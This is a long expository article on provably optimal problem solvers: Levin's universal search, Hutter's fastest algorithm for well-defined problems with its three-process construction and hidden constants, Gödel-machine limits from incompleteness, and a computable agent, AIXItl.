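# Provably optimal self-improving problem solvers: Hutter search, the Gödel machine and their empirical successors

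## Programs, proofs and Levin's universal search

A universal problem solver is a computer program that handles a whole class of problems. Some are provably optimal, meaning that no other program is faster by more than a fixed amount on any problem in the class. This line of work goes back to *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin. Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, widened the class to every problem with a precise mathematical specification in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). In *Gödel Machines* (2003), his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. More recent systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, also rewrite their own code but rely on tests instead of proofs.

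The question behind this work is easy to state. Can one write a single program that no other program beats by much, on any problem? One would expect not, since a general program ought to lose to a specialist. Levin showed that the general program can keep up, provided that answers are quick to check and that "by much" leaves out constant factors. The second proviso turns out to be enormous. (Some problems have no fastest program at all, by Blum's speed-up theorem, so "any problem" needs some care too.)

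### Programs as strings, time as steps

The standard model of a computer in this theory is the Turing machine, which consists of a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. A universal Turing machine takes as input the rule table of any Turing machine M, followed by M's own input, and simulates M step by step. Levin (2020) recalls in *Fundamentals of Computing* that the first computers needed new wiring for each new function, until John von Neumann suggested supplying a description of the function along with the data. In Levin's construction, the simulation takes c²·T steps, where T is the number of steps M takes and c is the length of M's table. The slowdown factor c² depends on the program but not on its input, and most theorems in this field give bounds of this kind.

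On a universal machine, a program is a finite string of bits. One can list all programs, shortest first (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on), and run each one. Many are gibberish and many never halt. No general method can identify in advance which ones never halt, so a procedure that runs all programs has to ration the time it gives each one.

Running time here means the number of steps. That number is only meaningful up to a constant factor, because redesigning a machine so that each cell holds what several cells held before lets it do the same computation in a fraction of the steps. Computer scientists therefore compare running times with O() notation. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if the ratio f(n)/g(n) stays below some fixed number for all n. Both 3n² and 10^42·n² are therefore O(n²). The factors 3 and 10^42, which the notation omits, are called hidden constants. A program is asymptotically optimal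 if, on large enough inputs, it is as fast as the best competitor up to a constant factor.

Hutter warns that big-O notation can mislead badly, since 10^42 counts as O(1). Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* illustrates the same point with an Olympic 100-metre final, where the last runner may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but still loses.

### Proofs that a machine can check

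Hutter's and Schmidhuber's machines also work with proofs, and a proof too is a string. A formal system consists of axioms and a few rules of inference, such as the rule that B follows from A and "A implies B". A proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the last formula is the theorem. Checking a proof is mechanical, and Hutter estimates that the number of steps grows at most with the square of the proof's length. Levin defines a proof system as a computable function that takes a string, tests whether it is an acceptable proof, and outputs the statement proved.

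Given such a checker, a program can find every theorem of the system by running the checker on all strings in order of length and keeping the ones that pass. The number of strings doubles with each extra bit, so the program reaches a 1,000-bit proof only after trying about 2^1000 other strings. The method is slow but completely mechanical, and it covers statements about programs as well as numbers. A formal system can express "programs p and q give the same output on every input" and "program p takes n steps on input x". A long enough search through proofs can therefore find facts about the correctness and speed of programs that nobody had thought of.

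Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limit what the search can find. The first applies to any formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, has proofs a machine can check, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Some true statements have no proof in such a system. Levin derives this in a few lines from exhaustive proof search, using only ideas already introduced here.

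No consistent system that covers arithmetic can prove or refute every statement of the form "program a outputs 0". Suppose one could. Then a predictor could decide any such statement by searching through all proofs until it found one that proves or refutes it. One could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and outputs 1 if the statement is proved and 0 if it is refuted. Either way, the predictor would be wrong about this program. But the system can prove the outcome of any computation that halts, so if it is consistent it cannot be wrong about one, which is a contradiction. In fact, the search never ends for this program, so the program never outputs anything. The statement that it outputs 0 is therefore false, but the system cannot refute it.

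The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. One can carry out the argument above inside the system, as a formal proof that if the system is consistent, the contrary program does not output 0. If the system could also prove its consistency, it could refute the claim that the program outputs 0. The predictor would find that refutation, the contrary program would then output 0, and the system would be inconsistent.

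Because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a machine that acts only on proofs can miss useful changes to itself. Schmidhuber concedes that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove from its axioms. The second incompleteness theorem makes it hard for a machine to prove that it can trust a successor that relies on the same axioms.

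### Levin's search

Levin's method is for the many problems whose solutions, like proofs, are slow to find but fast to check. His *Universal Sequential Search Problems* defines a search problem as finding, for a given x, some y of comparable length that has a certain relation to x, where a program can test the relation in time comparable to the length of x. ("Comparable" allows for any fixed power.) Examples include factoring and finding a short, fast program that prints a given string. *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page on Levin's website, points out that all such problems amount to inverting an easily computed function. Factoring inverts multiplication, and finding a proof inverts the easy step of reading off the theorem from the end of a proof.

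If one does not know which of two methods is faster, one can alternate between them step by step and take at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. Schmidhuber gives the example of a planner choosing between depth-first and breadth-first search, two ways of exploring a tree of options. Levin's search does the same with all programs. Since there are infinitely many, they cannot all have equal shares of the computing time, so each program p gets the fraction 2^(−l(p)), where l(p) is its length in bits, and each extra bit halves the share. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, the search applies the easy function to y and compares the result with x, using the program's own share of the time for this check. The search ends when a candidate passes.

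Suppose now that some program p solves the problem for x, and write t⁺ for the steps it takes to run plus the steps it takes to check its answer. Since p gets one step in every 2^l(p), the search is over after at most

2^l(p) · t⁺ steps,

or earlier if another program gets there first. Nobody has to know p in advance or prove anything about it, and programs that never halt do no harm beyond using up their shares. The bound holds for every successful p, so it holds for the fastest one. And since the factor 2^l(p) is the same for all x, the search is asymptotically optimal.

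The programs' shares of the computer's time must add up to at most 1, and with ordinary bit strings they don't. There are two strings of length 1, four of length 2 and eight of length 3, so the strings of any one length would use up all the time. A prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, solves this. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, and their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Kraft's inequality states that the shares in a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1. To see why, suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the results are written as bits. The chance that the sequence begins with a given program p is exactly 2^(−l(p)), which is p's share. No sequence can begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to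 at most 1.

Prefix-free codes lengthen programs and so slow the search. A crude one writes every bit twice and ends with 01, which turns a 20-bit program into a 42-bit one and the factor 2^20 into 2^42. Better codes waste far fewer bits, but each superfluous bit that the universal machine requires still doubles the search time, as Levin stresses in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, a text based on a 2021 talk.

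An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs in parallel, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that runs them in rounds. The first round has a time limit of T = 2. Each round runs all programs of up to log₂ T bits, shortest first, for at most T·2^(−l(p)) steps each, where l(p) is the length of program p. If none succeeds, T doubles and the next round starts from the beginning. By Kraft's inequality, a round takes at most T steps, so all rounds up to the last take at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. Chedid derives a total below 2^(l(p)+1)·t⁺ by assuming that the last round gives the successful program exactly the steps it needs. If the program needs only slightly more than half of those steps, the total can be almost twice as large. In both cases, the restarts add only a small factor compared with 2^l(p).

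In effect, the rounds try candidate programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time. An answer's Kt complexity, as Levin calls it, is the minimum of this sum over all programs that produce the answer, with checking time included in the running time. The search is still brute force, but it orders answers by Kt complexity instead of length, so a short proof that is harder to find than a long one comes later.

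The 1973 paper contains none of this detail. Its Theorem 2 states in one sentence that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a multiplicative constant and an additive term comparable to the length of x. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor*, observes that the missing description was one reason the theorem got little notice. The other was the rest of the paper, in which Levin showed, independently of Stephen Cook in the West, that certain search problems are universal, meaning that every other search problem reduces to them. Andrey Kolmogorov, Levin's thesis adviser, had thought the optimal search too abstract. Levin recalls that Kolmogorov agreed to include it when Levin was in trouble with the authorities and hurrying to publish what he had.

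### SIMPLE and SEARCH

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity gives two variants that Hutter compares. The first, SIMPLE, does not use prefix-free codes. It lists all programs as p₁, p₂, p₃, … and runs p₁ every second step, p₂ every second remaining step, p₃ every second step remaining after that, and so on. The programs therefore run in the order 1213121412131215…, and their shares of the steps, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, add up to 1. If p_k solves the problem, SIMPLE solves it in at most 2^k·t⁺ + 2^(k−1) steps.

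The exponent is now the program's position in the list, which is far larger than its length. If the list runs through all bit strings, shortest first, a 20-bit program is somewhere between the one-millionth and two-millionth place, so its factor under SIMPLE has more than 300,000 digits. SEARCH, the second variant, works in phases like the version with the doubling time limit. In phase i it runs every program of fewer than i bits for 2^i·2^(−l(p)) steps. Its factor is 2^(K(k)+O(1)), where K(k), the Kolmogorov complexity of k, is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. That length is at most about 2·log₂ k, so for the same program the factor is at most around 2^40, up to a constant.

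Hutter shows that SEARCH is not asymptotically better than SIMPLE as k grows, although Li and Vitányi suggest that it is. SEARCH is a program, so it appears in SIMPLE's list. SIMPLE gives it a fixed fraction of the steps, and is therefore slower than SEARCH by at most a fixed factor. The proof is correct, but O() notation hides the size of that factor, which is 2 to the power of SEARCH's position in the list. Hutter recommends SEARCH in practice.

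### What the factor costs

Suppose a solver needs 10^6 steps, including the check. If it is 20 bits long, the factor 2^20 is about a million, so the search takes about 10^12 steps. A computer that does a billion steps per second finishes in about 17 minutes. If the solver is 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30 and the search takes about 10^36 steps, which would take the same computer more than two billion times the age of the universe.

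A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters long. Levin estimates that the visible universe holds fewer than 2^306 atoms, and a program of 306 bits, or about 38 characters, has a slowdown factor of 2^306. Schmidhuber puts the slowdown of universal search at typically far more than 10^1000, which corresponds to programs of more than about 3,300 bits, or a few hundred characters.

The factor also determines which program finishes first. Suppose a problem has a crude solver of 30 bits that takes 2^n steps on inputs of size n, and a clever one of 100 bits that takes n² steps. The search reaches the crude solver's answer after 2^(30+n) steps and the clever one's after 2^100·n². The crude solver finishes first up to n = 82. The clever one finishes first from n = 83, but by then the search needs nearly 10^34 steps. The optimality theorem holds for this search, but the search benefits from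 the clever solver only on inputs that no computer will ever finish processing.

Levin doubts that the constants must be so large. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. He admits that this is a feeling, and the evidence is thin, since mathematicians build on existing knowledge, which may explain more of their success than any universal method does. He also poses a formal question, which he leaves open, about whether every algorithm for a universal search problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs, or whether some algorithm cannot. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied the related question of whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

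Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic probability theory, proposed a more practical remedy in 1985, which Chedid thinks deserves more attention. A solver that keeps its earlier solutions can write a new one as a short series of references to them. If that shrinks the 100-bit program above to 20 bits, the search takes 10^12 steps instead of 10^36. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver is a working system built on this idea. Reusing solutions helps only if the earlier problems resemble the new one.

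### Where checking fails

The theorem holds despite large constants, but it applies only to search problems. A program picked from a list of all programs can output anything, so the search has to check each output to recognize a solution. If checking an answer is as hard as computing it, a universal search gains nothing. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer method takes c·n^2.81 for some constant c. A method that takes only on the order of n² log n steps may exist, but Levin's search could not exploit it, because every candidate product needs a check, and the best check that Hutter knew of took at least c·n^2.81 steps. Repeating that check for a large number of candidates makes the search slower than the method already in use.

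Yes-or-no questions fail in another way, because a no does not in general come with evidence that can be checked quickly. One such question is whether a logical formula has an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the whole formula true. If the answer is yes, the assignment is evidence that can be checked quickly, but on a formula without a solution the plain search runs for ever. Trakhtenbrot notes that Levin's theorem claims optimality only for those x that have a solution. Whether some algorithm is optimal for both kinds of x was an open question, which he credits to Juris Hartmanis.

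The worst case is an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible over its whole life. Schmidhuber concludes that such an agent could test only one program, because measuring the program's total reward would take the agent's entire life. Stopping each test early does not help much, since early results can mislead. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent may open one of two boxes per round. In round n the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box is the better choice for nine rounds, so a search that rewards past success settles on "open the left box". In round ten the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024, and from then on the gap grows without limit. An agent that had worked out the rule would have switched in time. Trials in the real world are also often impossible to undo. A simulated robot can return to its starting position before the next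 program is tested, but a real robot that has fallen off a cliff cannot.

In such cases, something else must replace the check. For well-defined problems, Hutter used a proof that a program gives the right answer on every input. Once the search has found this proof, the program's answers need no checking.

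## Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

Hutter's algorithm, also known as Hutter search or HSEARCH, starts from a specification of a problem, which can be a formal definition or a slow program that gives the right answers. The algorithm searches through proofs for faster programs that give the same answers, while running the best program it has so far. Hutter shows that on large inputs it takes at most about five times as long as any competitor that has a proof of correctness and a time bound that is quick to compute. Without some such condition the result would be false, because some problems have no fastest program.

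### Problems without a fastest program

Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 in what is now called the speed-up theorem. For any computable standard of what counts as much faster, such as an exponential gain, Blum constructed a computable function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that standard on all but finitely many inputs. With the exponential standard, if the first program takes 2^s steps on a large enough input, the second takes at most s. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end. All of these programs run on the same machine, so the gains do not come from redesigning it so that each cell holds more.

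The programs in such a sequence keep getting longer, and Hutter points out that no program can generate the sequence. Schmidhuber describes the theorem as based on "certain incomputable predicates", which is a little misleading because the functions are computable and only the sequence of speed-ups is incomputable.

No algorithm can stay within a constant factor of every program in a sequence like this. Hutter therefore counts a program p as a competitor only if a fixed formal system can prove that p gives the answer the specification requires on every input, and that p never takes more steps than some computable function t_p, its time bound. Most excluded programs fail the first condition. The second excludes very little by itself, because a program's own step count is always a valid time bound for it.

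Blum's theorem and Hutter's together imply that some very fast programs exist but cannot be proved correct from these axioms. Hutter's algorithm, M, can compute one of Blum's functions, so another program computes that function exponentially faster than M on large inputs. If that program could be proved correct from these axioms, M would be slower than it by at most a constant factor, which is a contradiction.

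How much the provability condition limits M in practice depends on the problem. Hutter considers the condition fairly weak, since people who design an algorithm for a well-specified task usually prove that it works and often prove a good time bound as well. Numerical methods with guaranteed precision also qualify. But M will not use a heuristic that always gives the right answer if nobody can prove that it does, however fast it is. Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

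### The theorem

Let p\* be the specification and x the input. Hutter's Theorem 1 gives a bound on the running time of M that holds for every competitor p:

time_M(x) ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p.

The first term contains t_p(x), the proved upper bound on the number of steps p takes on x. The second contains time_tp(x), the time needed to compute that bound, which is usually much less than the time needed to run p. If the bound is 2n³ for inputs of size n, for example, computing it only requires cubing n and doubling the result. The hidden constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. The constant d_p grows exponentially with the lengths of the program and its bound, and c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

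The inequality holds for all competitors p at once, so the smallest right-hand side applies for each input. Nobody has to know the program that gives it, its time bound or the proof in advance. On large inputs, the first term dominates if the time bound is much quicker to compute than the answer.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of n × n matrices, where Levin's search fails because it has no quick way to check the answer. The initial program p\* is the schoolbook method. Each of the n² entries of the product takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so p\* takes n²(2n − 1) steps, counting each arithmetic operation as one step, and 2n³ is a valid time bound. The cleverer method takes c·n^2.81 steps for some constant c, and evaluating that expression takes on the order of log² n steps. By Theorem 1, M multiplies the matrices in at most 5c·n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms, even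 though it was given only the schoolbook method.

That is no use to someone who already has the cleverer method and could run it directly. M becomes interesting if there is a still better method that nobody has discovered, say one that takes d·n² log n steps for some constant d. Hutter writes that M is then guaranteed to take at most 5d·n² log n steps plus a constant. This slightly overstates the guarantee, which also requires that the formal system can prove that the method multiplies matrices correctly and meets the time bound.

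Some programs have a correctness proof but no time bound that is quick to compute. Hutter gives the example of programs for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For these programs, the step count itself can serve as the time bound t_p(x). Computing it requires running the program and counting its steps, so time_tp(x) is about as large as t_p(x), and the bound on M becomes (5 + d_p) times the program's running time, plus c_p. M is still asymptotically optimal, but with an enormous multiplicative constant like that of Levin's search.

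### The three processes

M runs three processes in parallel, which Hutter labels A, B and C. Out of every ten steps, A and B get one each and C gets eight.

Process A goes through all proofs in the formal system in order of length and checks the last formula of each. If that formula has the form "for every input y, p and p\* give the same output, and t(y) is at least the number of steps p takes on y", A adds the pair (p, t) to a list. The same program can appear on the list many times with different time bounds, some of them much too high. A does not use the input x, so someone solving many instances of one problem can spend the time c_p only once by saving A's state after the first instance and resuming from there.

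Process B must compare the programs on the list again for every input x, because the best program for one input may be a poor choice for another. For example, a time bound of 100n steps is worse than one of n² for inputs smaller than 100 and better for inputs larger than 100. B therefore evaluates each time bound t on x. Some of these evaluations may take very long or never end, so B runs them all in parallel, as in Levin's search, and gives the pair (p, t) a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of its time, where l is length in bits. Prefix-free codes keep the sum of the shares at or below 1. Whenever an evaluation ends with a lower number than any before, B records that number as t_fast and the program as p_fast.

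Process C runs the current p_fast, initially p\*, on x for one step. If the program has not finished, C starts again from the beginning with whatever p_fast is by then, doubling the number of steps each time. When a run finishes, C prints the answer and stops all three processes. It does not check the answer, because A has already supplied a proof that the program is correct.

An example with unrealistically small numbers shows how the processes interact. Suppose C has run p\* for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps without success. By then A has found a program q, and B has computed that q needs at most 10,000 steps on this input. C now runs q for 1,024 steps and gets no answer. During that run, B finishes computing a bound of 1,500 steps for another program, r. C starts r with a limit of 2,048 steps and gets the answer after 1,500. C's runs took 1,023 + 1,024 + 1,500 = 3,547 steps altogether.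 Since C gets 80% of the time, M took about 4,430 steps, roughly three times what r alone would have needed.

In Levin's search, the winning program p gets only one step in every 2^l(p), so the exponential factor multiplies its entire running time. M also allocates tiny shares, but only for evaluating time bounds, so the factor multiplies time_tp(x) instead. Once B has computed t_p(x), C can spend most of the machine's time on a single program. For two matrices with a million rows each, the schoolbook method takes about 2·10^18 steps, while evaluating its time bound takes on the order of log² n steps, or about 400. Unlike Levin's search, M must also find a proof, which adds the constant c_p to its running time.

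Hutter's analysis assumes a machine that can simulate a program, interrupt it and switch between processes without losing any time. An ordinary sequential computer can run the processes in rounds of doubling length, which slows A and B by a factor of at most four and leaves C unchanged. Hutter also sketches a version for problems in which the input arrives bit by bit and the program must respond along the way. In this version, C keeps copies of the input and output so far to let each new program start from the beginning, and B restarts at doubling intervals to account for the longer input. The same bound holds with a slightly larger d_p.

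### Where the factor 5 comes from

T_B is the time at which B finishes evaluating t_p(x). If C finds an answer before T_B, M has taken fewer than T_B steps. Otherwise, t_fast is at most t_p(x) from T_B on. C may still be running some other program at that point, and that run may produce an answer. If it doesn't, the next run, which is twice as long, may already be long enough for p_fast to finish. Hutter shows that M finishes by 4·T_B in all these cases. T_B is the sum of the time A takes to reach the proof, which does not depend on x, and the time B takes to evaluate the bound, which is proportional to time_tp(x). Multiplied by four, these give the terms c_p and d_p·time_tp(x).

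In the remaining case, t_p(x) is large compared with T_B. C then has to keep doubling its limit k until k exceeds t_fast, so the first sufficient limit is at most 2·t_fast. The runs up to and including the one with this limit take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + k steps, which is less than 2k and hence less than 4·t_fast. Since C gets only 80% of the time, the total time is less than 4·t_fast / 0.8 = 5·t_fast.

Because it doubles the limit each time, C can therefore use up to four times as many steps as the program needs. Overshooting contributes a factor of up to two, and the discarded runs contribute another. Suppose a program needs 1,024 steps. A run succeeds only if it ends before its limit, so the run with a limit of 1,024 fails and C goes on to 2,048. Hutter counts that last run in full, which brings the total to 4,095 steps, almost four times what the program needs. A program that needs 2,047 steps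 succeeds at the same limit, and 4,095 is only about twice that number.

Giving C a larger share of the time brings the factor down from 5 towards 4. With a share of 99% the factor is about 4.04, but A and B then have 0.5% each instead of 10%, so both hidden constants are twenty times as large. In general, one can reach 4 + ε for any positive ε, but the constants grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter wrote in 2002 that he could not reduce the factor further.

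Schmidhuber, however, credits Hutter search with a factor of 1 + ε. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different publications. The better one comes from Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a book mainly about an idealised learning agent called AIXI. According to the introduction on Hutter's web page for the book, it presents an algorithm that is as quick as the fastest one "save for a factor of 1+ε and lower-order additive terms".

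A small change to process C achieves the better factor. C pauses programs instead of restarting them and tracks the remainder, which is the number of steps the current program can still take under its time bound. C switches to a new program only if that program's bound is lower than the remainder. Once B has evaluated t_p(x), the remainder is at most t_p(x), since otherwise C would switch to p. From then on, the remainder falls by one with every step C takes, and no switch can raise it, so C finishes within t_p(x) further steps. If C gets 99% of the time, M takes at most T_B + 1.01·t_p(x) steps, with the factor rounded to two decimals. The additive terms already include C's steps before T_B. If A and B get half a percent each, these terms are five times as large as in the 2002 version.

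On large inputs, M's running time can therefore come arbitrarily close to that of the best provable competitor. The improvement doesn't help on small inputs, where the additive terms dominate. If p\* finishes before A has found its first useful proof, M amounts to running p\* with some overhead.

### Short programs that are also fast

Hutter concluded that the fastest program for a task is also among the shortest programs that provably solve it. One would expect the fastest program to often be long, full of special cases and clever tricks, and to become slow when compressed as much as possible. In Blum's sequences, the faster programs are indeed longer. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000), an earlier version of the 2002 paper, already contains Hutter's result and the factor 5.

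To state it, he needs a measure of how short a program for a given function can be. The most direct measure is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, but no algorithm can find this number or even approach it step by step, because there is no general way to tell whether two programs compute the same function. The Kolmogorov complexity of the program text p\* is also unsuitable, because p\* may contain code that never runs, and a program that prints p\* has to reproduce that code too.

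Hutter's solution is again to require a proof. He defines K″(p\*) as the length of the shortest program provably equivalent to p\*. An algorithm can approach this number from above by enumerating all proofs and recording each new shortest program, although it cannot determine when it has reached the minimum.

Theorem 2 then states that a single program has length at most K″(p\*) plus a constant and obeys the time bound of Theorem 1. The short proof takes p′ to be the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p\*. This program may be extremely slow, but M can use it as a specification. Inserting p′ into M in place of p\* gives a program that is as fast as M and longer than p′ only by the fixed length of M's own code.

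For example, suppose a function can be defined in 300 bits, but the best program for it is 50,000 bits long. If the long program has a quickly computable time bound, M with the short definition inserted takes asymptotically at most five times as long. M does not contain the long program's tricks, but its proof search finds them again on every run. Apart from the factor of five and the time needed to evaluate the bound, the long program therefore saves only a fixed amount of time, however large the input is.

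The fixed amount can be astronomical, and replacing p\* with p′ can make it larger. Hutter remarks that the constants become "slightly" different (his quotation marks). A proof that a fast program is equivalent to p\* must now be extended with a proof that p\* is equivalent to p′. Since A's search time doubles with every extra bit of proof, 1,000 extra bits multiply it by about 10^301. The new proof might be shorter than the old one, but nothing guarantees that.

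### Why M has no proof of its own correctness

M is correct because it prints only the output of p\* or of a program proven to agree with p\*. The Dutch computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that this reasoning cannot be turned into a proof within the formal system that A searches.

To see why, suppose that the system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the false one that a program which immediately prints 7 is equivalent to p\* and takes at most a few steps. A would eventually find that proof, B would record the program as the fastest, and C would run it and print 7. M would then be wrong on any input for which p\* runs long enough and the correct answer is not 7. So if M is correct on every input, the system is consistent. This argument can be formalized within the system. If the system could also prove that M is correct, it could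 therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

The proof of M's correctness therefore has to come from outside the system whose proofs M searches, and it rests on trust in the axioms. A stronger system that adds the consistency of the first as an axiom can supply this proof. But one would then want M to search the proofs of the stronger system, and that version of M again lacks a proof of correctness. The same difficulty is more serious for a machine that must prove something about its successor before switching to it.

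Theorem 2 establishes that M with p′ inserted is, up to a constant, no longer than the shortest program that provably computes the function. Hutter writes in his abstract that the most efficient program for a function is also among the shortest programs that provably compute it, but the formal system cannot prove that M with p′ inserted computes the function. For the same reason, M never enters its own list of competitors.

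### A version with a single loop

In 2017, Chedid simplified Hutter's construction by replacing its three parallel processes with one loop. His Modified Levin Search is built like his sequential version of Levin's search, with a time limit T that doubles each round. Each round goes through all proofs f of up to log₂ T bits and writes down the first T·2^(−l(f)) characters of each, where l(f) is the length of the proof. If the last formula shows that some program p is equivalent to p\* and has the time bound t, the loop evaluates t on the input for at most T·2^(−l(p)−l(t)) steps. At the end of the round, it takes the program with the lowest bound so far and runs it for at most T steps.

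The loop is easier to follow than M and runs at most one candidate program per round. Chedid also claims that it is much faster, taking at most on the order of l(f)²·t_p(x) steps with no additive constant, where f is the proof that led to the winning program. For a 1,000-bit proof, l(f)² would be about a million, whereas the same proof adds more than 2^1000 steps to Hutter's bound. If the claim were right, it would remove the main obstacle to using such an algorithm.

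Chedid's derivation does not support this claim. It assumes that the loop stops in a round whose limit T is no larger than t_p(x). But a round with limit T includes only proofs of up to log₂ T bits, so the loop does not reach a proof of 1,000 bits until T is at least 2^1000. If the program needs only a million steps on the given input, T is far above t_p(x) by the time the loop finds the proof. Finding the proof still takes exponential time, which the formula omits because of the assumption about T. The formula also omits the time needed to evaluate time bounds, because the share T·2^(−l(p)−l(t)) is too small to complete the evaluation until T has grown by the same factor that makes d_p so large.

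Even for inputs large enough for the assumption to hold, the factor l(f)² is in doubt. Checking a proof takes time proportional to the square of its length, and each round checks many proofs. Chedid calculates the checking time for all of them from the length of the successful one. But later rounds include ever longer proofs, with no upper bound on their length, so his calculation does not show that the factor stays constant as inputs grow.

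Chedid's loop also lacks a program to run at the start, whereas M's process C starts with p\*. If p\* solves a small instance in 1,000 steps, M returns the answer after about 2,500 steps, long before A has found anything. Modified Levin Search cannot return one until it has found its first proof.

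## How large the hidden constants are

Both constants in Hutter's bound follow from how M divides its time. Process A, which searches for proofs, gets a tenth of the machine's steps. Let l be the length in bits of the shortest proof that a program p is correct and keeps to its time bound. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) strings of up to l bits, and checking each takes at most on the order of l² steps, so A finds the proof within 10·2^(l+1)·O(l²) steps. M can take up to four times as long as its preparations, which is how Hutter arrives at

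c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²).

Process B, which evaluates time bounds, also gets a tenth of the steps and spends a fraction 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of them on the bound t_p. Dividing by both shares and multiplying by four again gives

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)).

A sharper analysis would not lower c_p much, because A has to reject about 2^l shorter strings before it reaches an l-bit proof.

For a program p without a quickly computable time bound, d_p is even larger than the factor in Levin's search. The bound t_p is then a program that runs p and counts its steps. Since t_p contains the text of p, l(t_p) is slightly more than l(p), and d_p is more than 2^(2·l(p)), the square of Levin's factor. Chedid gives 40·2^l(p) for this case, which is correct only if the code for the pair (p, t_p) does not contain p twice.

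### A proof of two lines

A proof of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters long, or roughly two lines of print. If the constant factor hidden in O(l²) is 1, c_p is 40·2^1001·10^6, or about 10^309 steps. If the program and its time bound total 500 bits, d_p is about 10^152. For a proof of 10,000 characters, or a few printed pages, c_p has about 24,000 digits.

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. That is enough to cover c_p only if the proof is no longer than about 375 bits, or 47 characters. Those 47 characters must include the program and its time bound, because the last line of the proof has to state both. More computing power hardly helps, since doubling the number of operations allows a proof only about one bit longer. Waiting hardly helps either, since *Universal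 Limits on Computation* estimates that the number of operations an observer in an accelerating universe can still carry out is comparable to Lloyd's figure.

Computers built by people have done far less. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives a rough total of 10^30 operations, enough for proofs of about 80 bits, or ten characters. That estimate is old, but even a thousandfold increase since then would add only about ten bits.

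Schmidhuber writes that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe, and that one may regard both Levin's and Hutter's searches as academic exercises. He quotes Levin as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite".

### When the search would pay for itself

Suppose an undiscovered method multiplies two n × n matrices in n² log n steps, and its shortest proof has 1,000 bits. How large must the matrices be before M, by finding this method, beats the known n^2.81 method? For simplicity, let the constant factors of both methods be 1.

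M avoids almost all of the n^2.81 steps, but its search for a proof takes about 10^309 steps. It breaks even when n^2.81 reaches that number, at n of about 10^110. At that size the new method needs only about 10^223 steps, including M's factor of 5, so the search takes up practically all of M's running time. A matrix that large has 10^220 entries, but by Lloyd's estimate the universe can hold only 10^90 bits. At one bit per entry, the largest matrix that would fit has 10^45 rows.

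For matrices with a million rows, the n^2.81 method takes about 7·10^16 steps. The search would save time overall on a single multiplication only if the proof were no longer than 39 bits, or about five characters.

M can reuse A's results and so incurs c_p only once, but it would have to multiply million-row matrices about 10^292 times to save as much time as it spent finding the 1,000-bit proof. Reuse also doesn't reduce d_p, because B must evaluate the time bounds again for every input. Even if M were given all the proofs, Hutter's bound would guarantee a gain only for matrices with about 10^56 rows or more, again assuming that the program and its bound have 500 bits. A user could avoid this overhead by taking the new program from A's list and running it directly, but only after A had found it.

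### AIXItl

Hutter applied the same technique to an agent that acts in an unknown environment. His ideal agent, AIXI, proceeds in cycles. In each one it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward under this mixture. No computer can calculate that action exactly, so Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a computable version, AIXItl, which has to compete only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. (Here l is the length of a program and L that of a proof.)

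AIXItl searches directly among programs that choose actions, whatever method they use. Hutter rejects the more obvious approach, which keeps AIXI's planning and limits only the environments it considers, because the resulting agent is guaranteed to do well only against other agents that plan by brute force. In chess, it would beat any player that examines all continuations within t steps per move, but such players are very weak.

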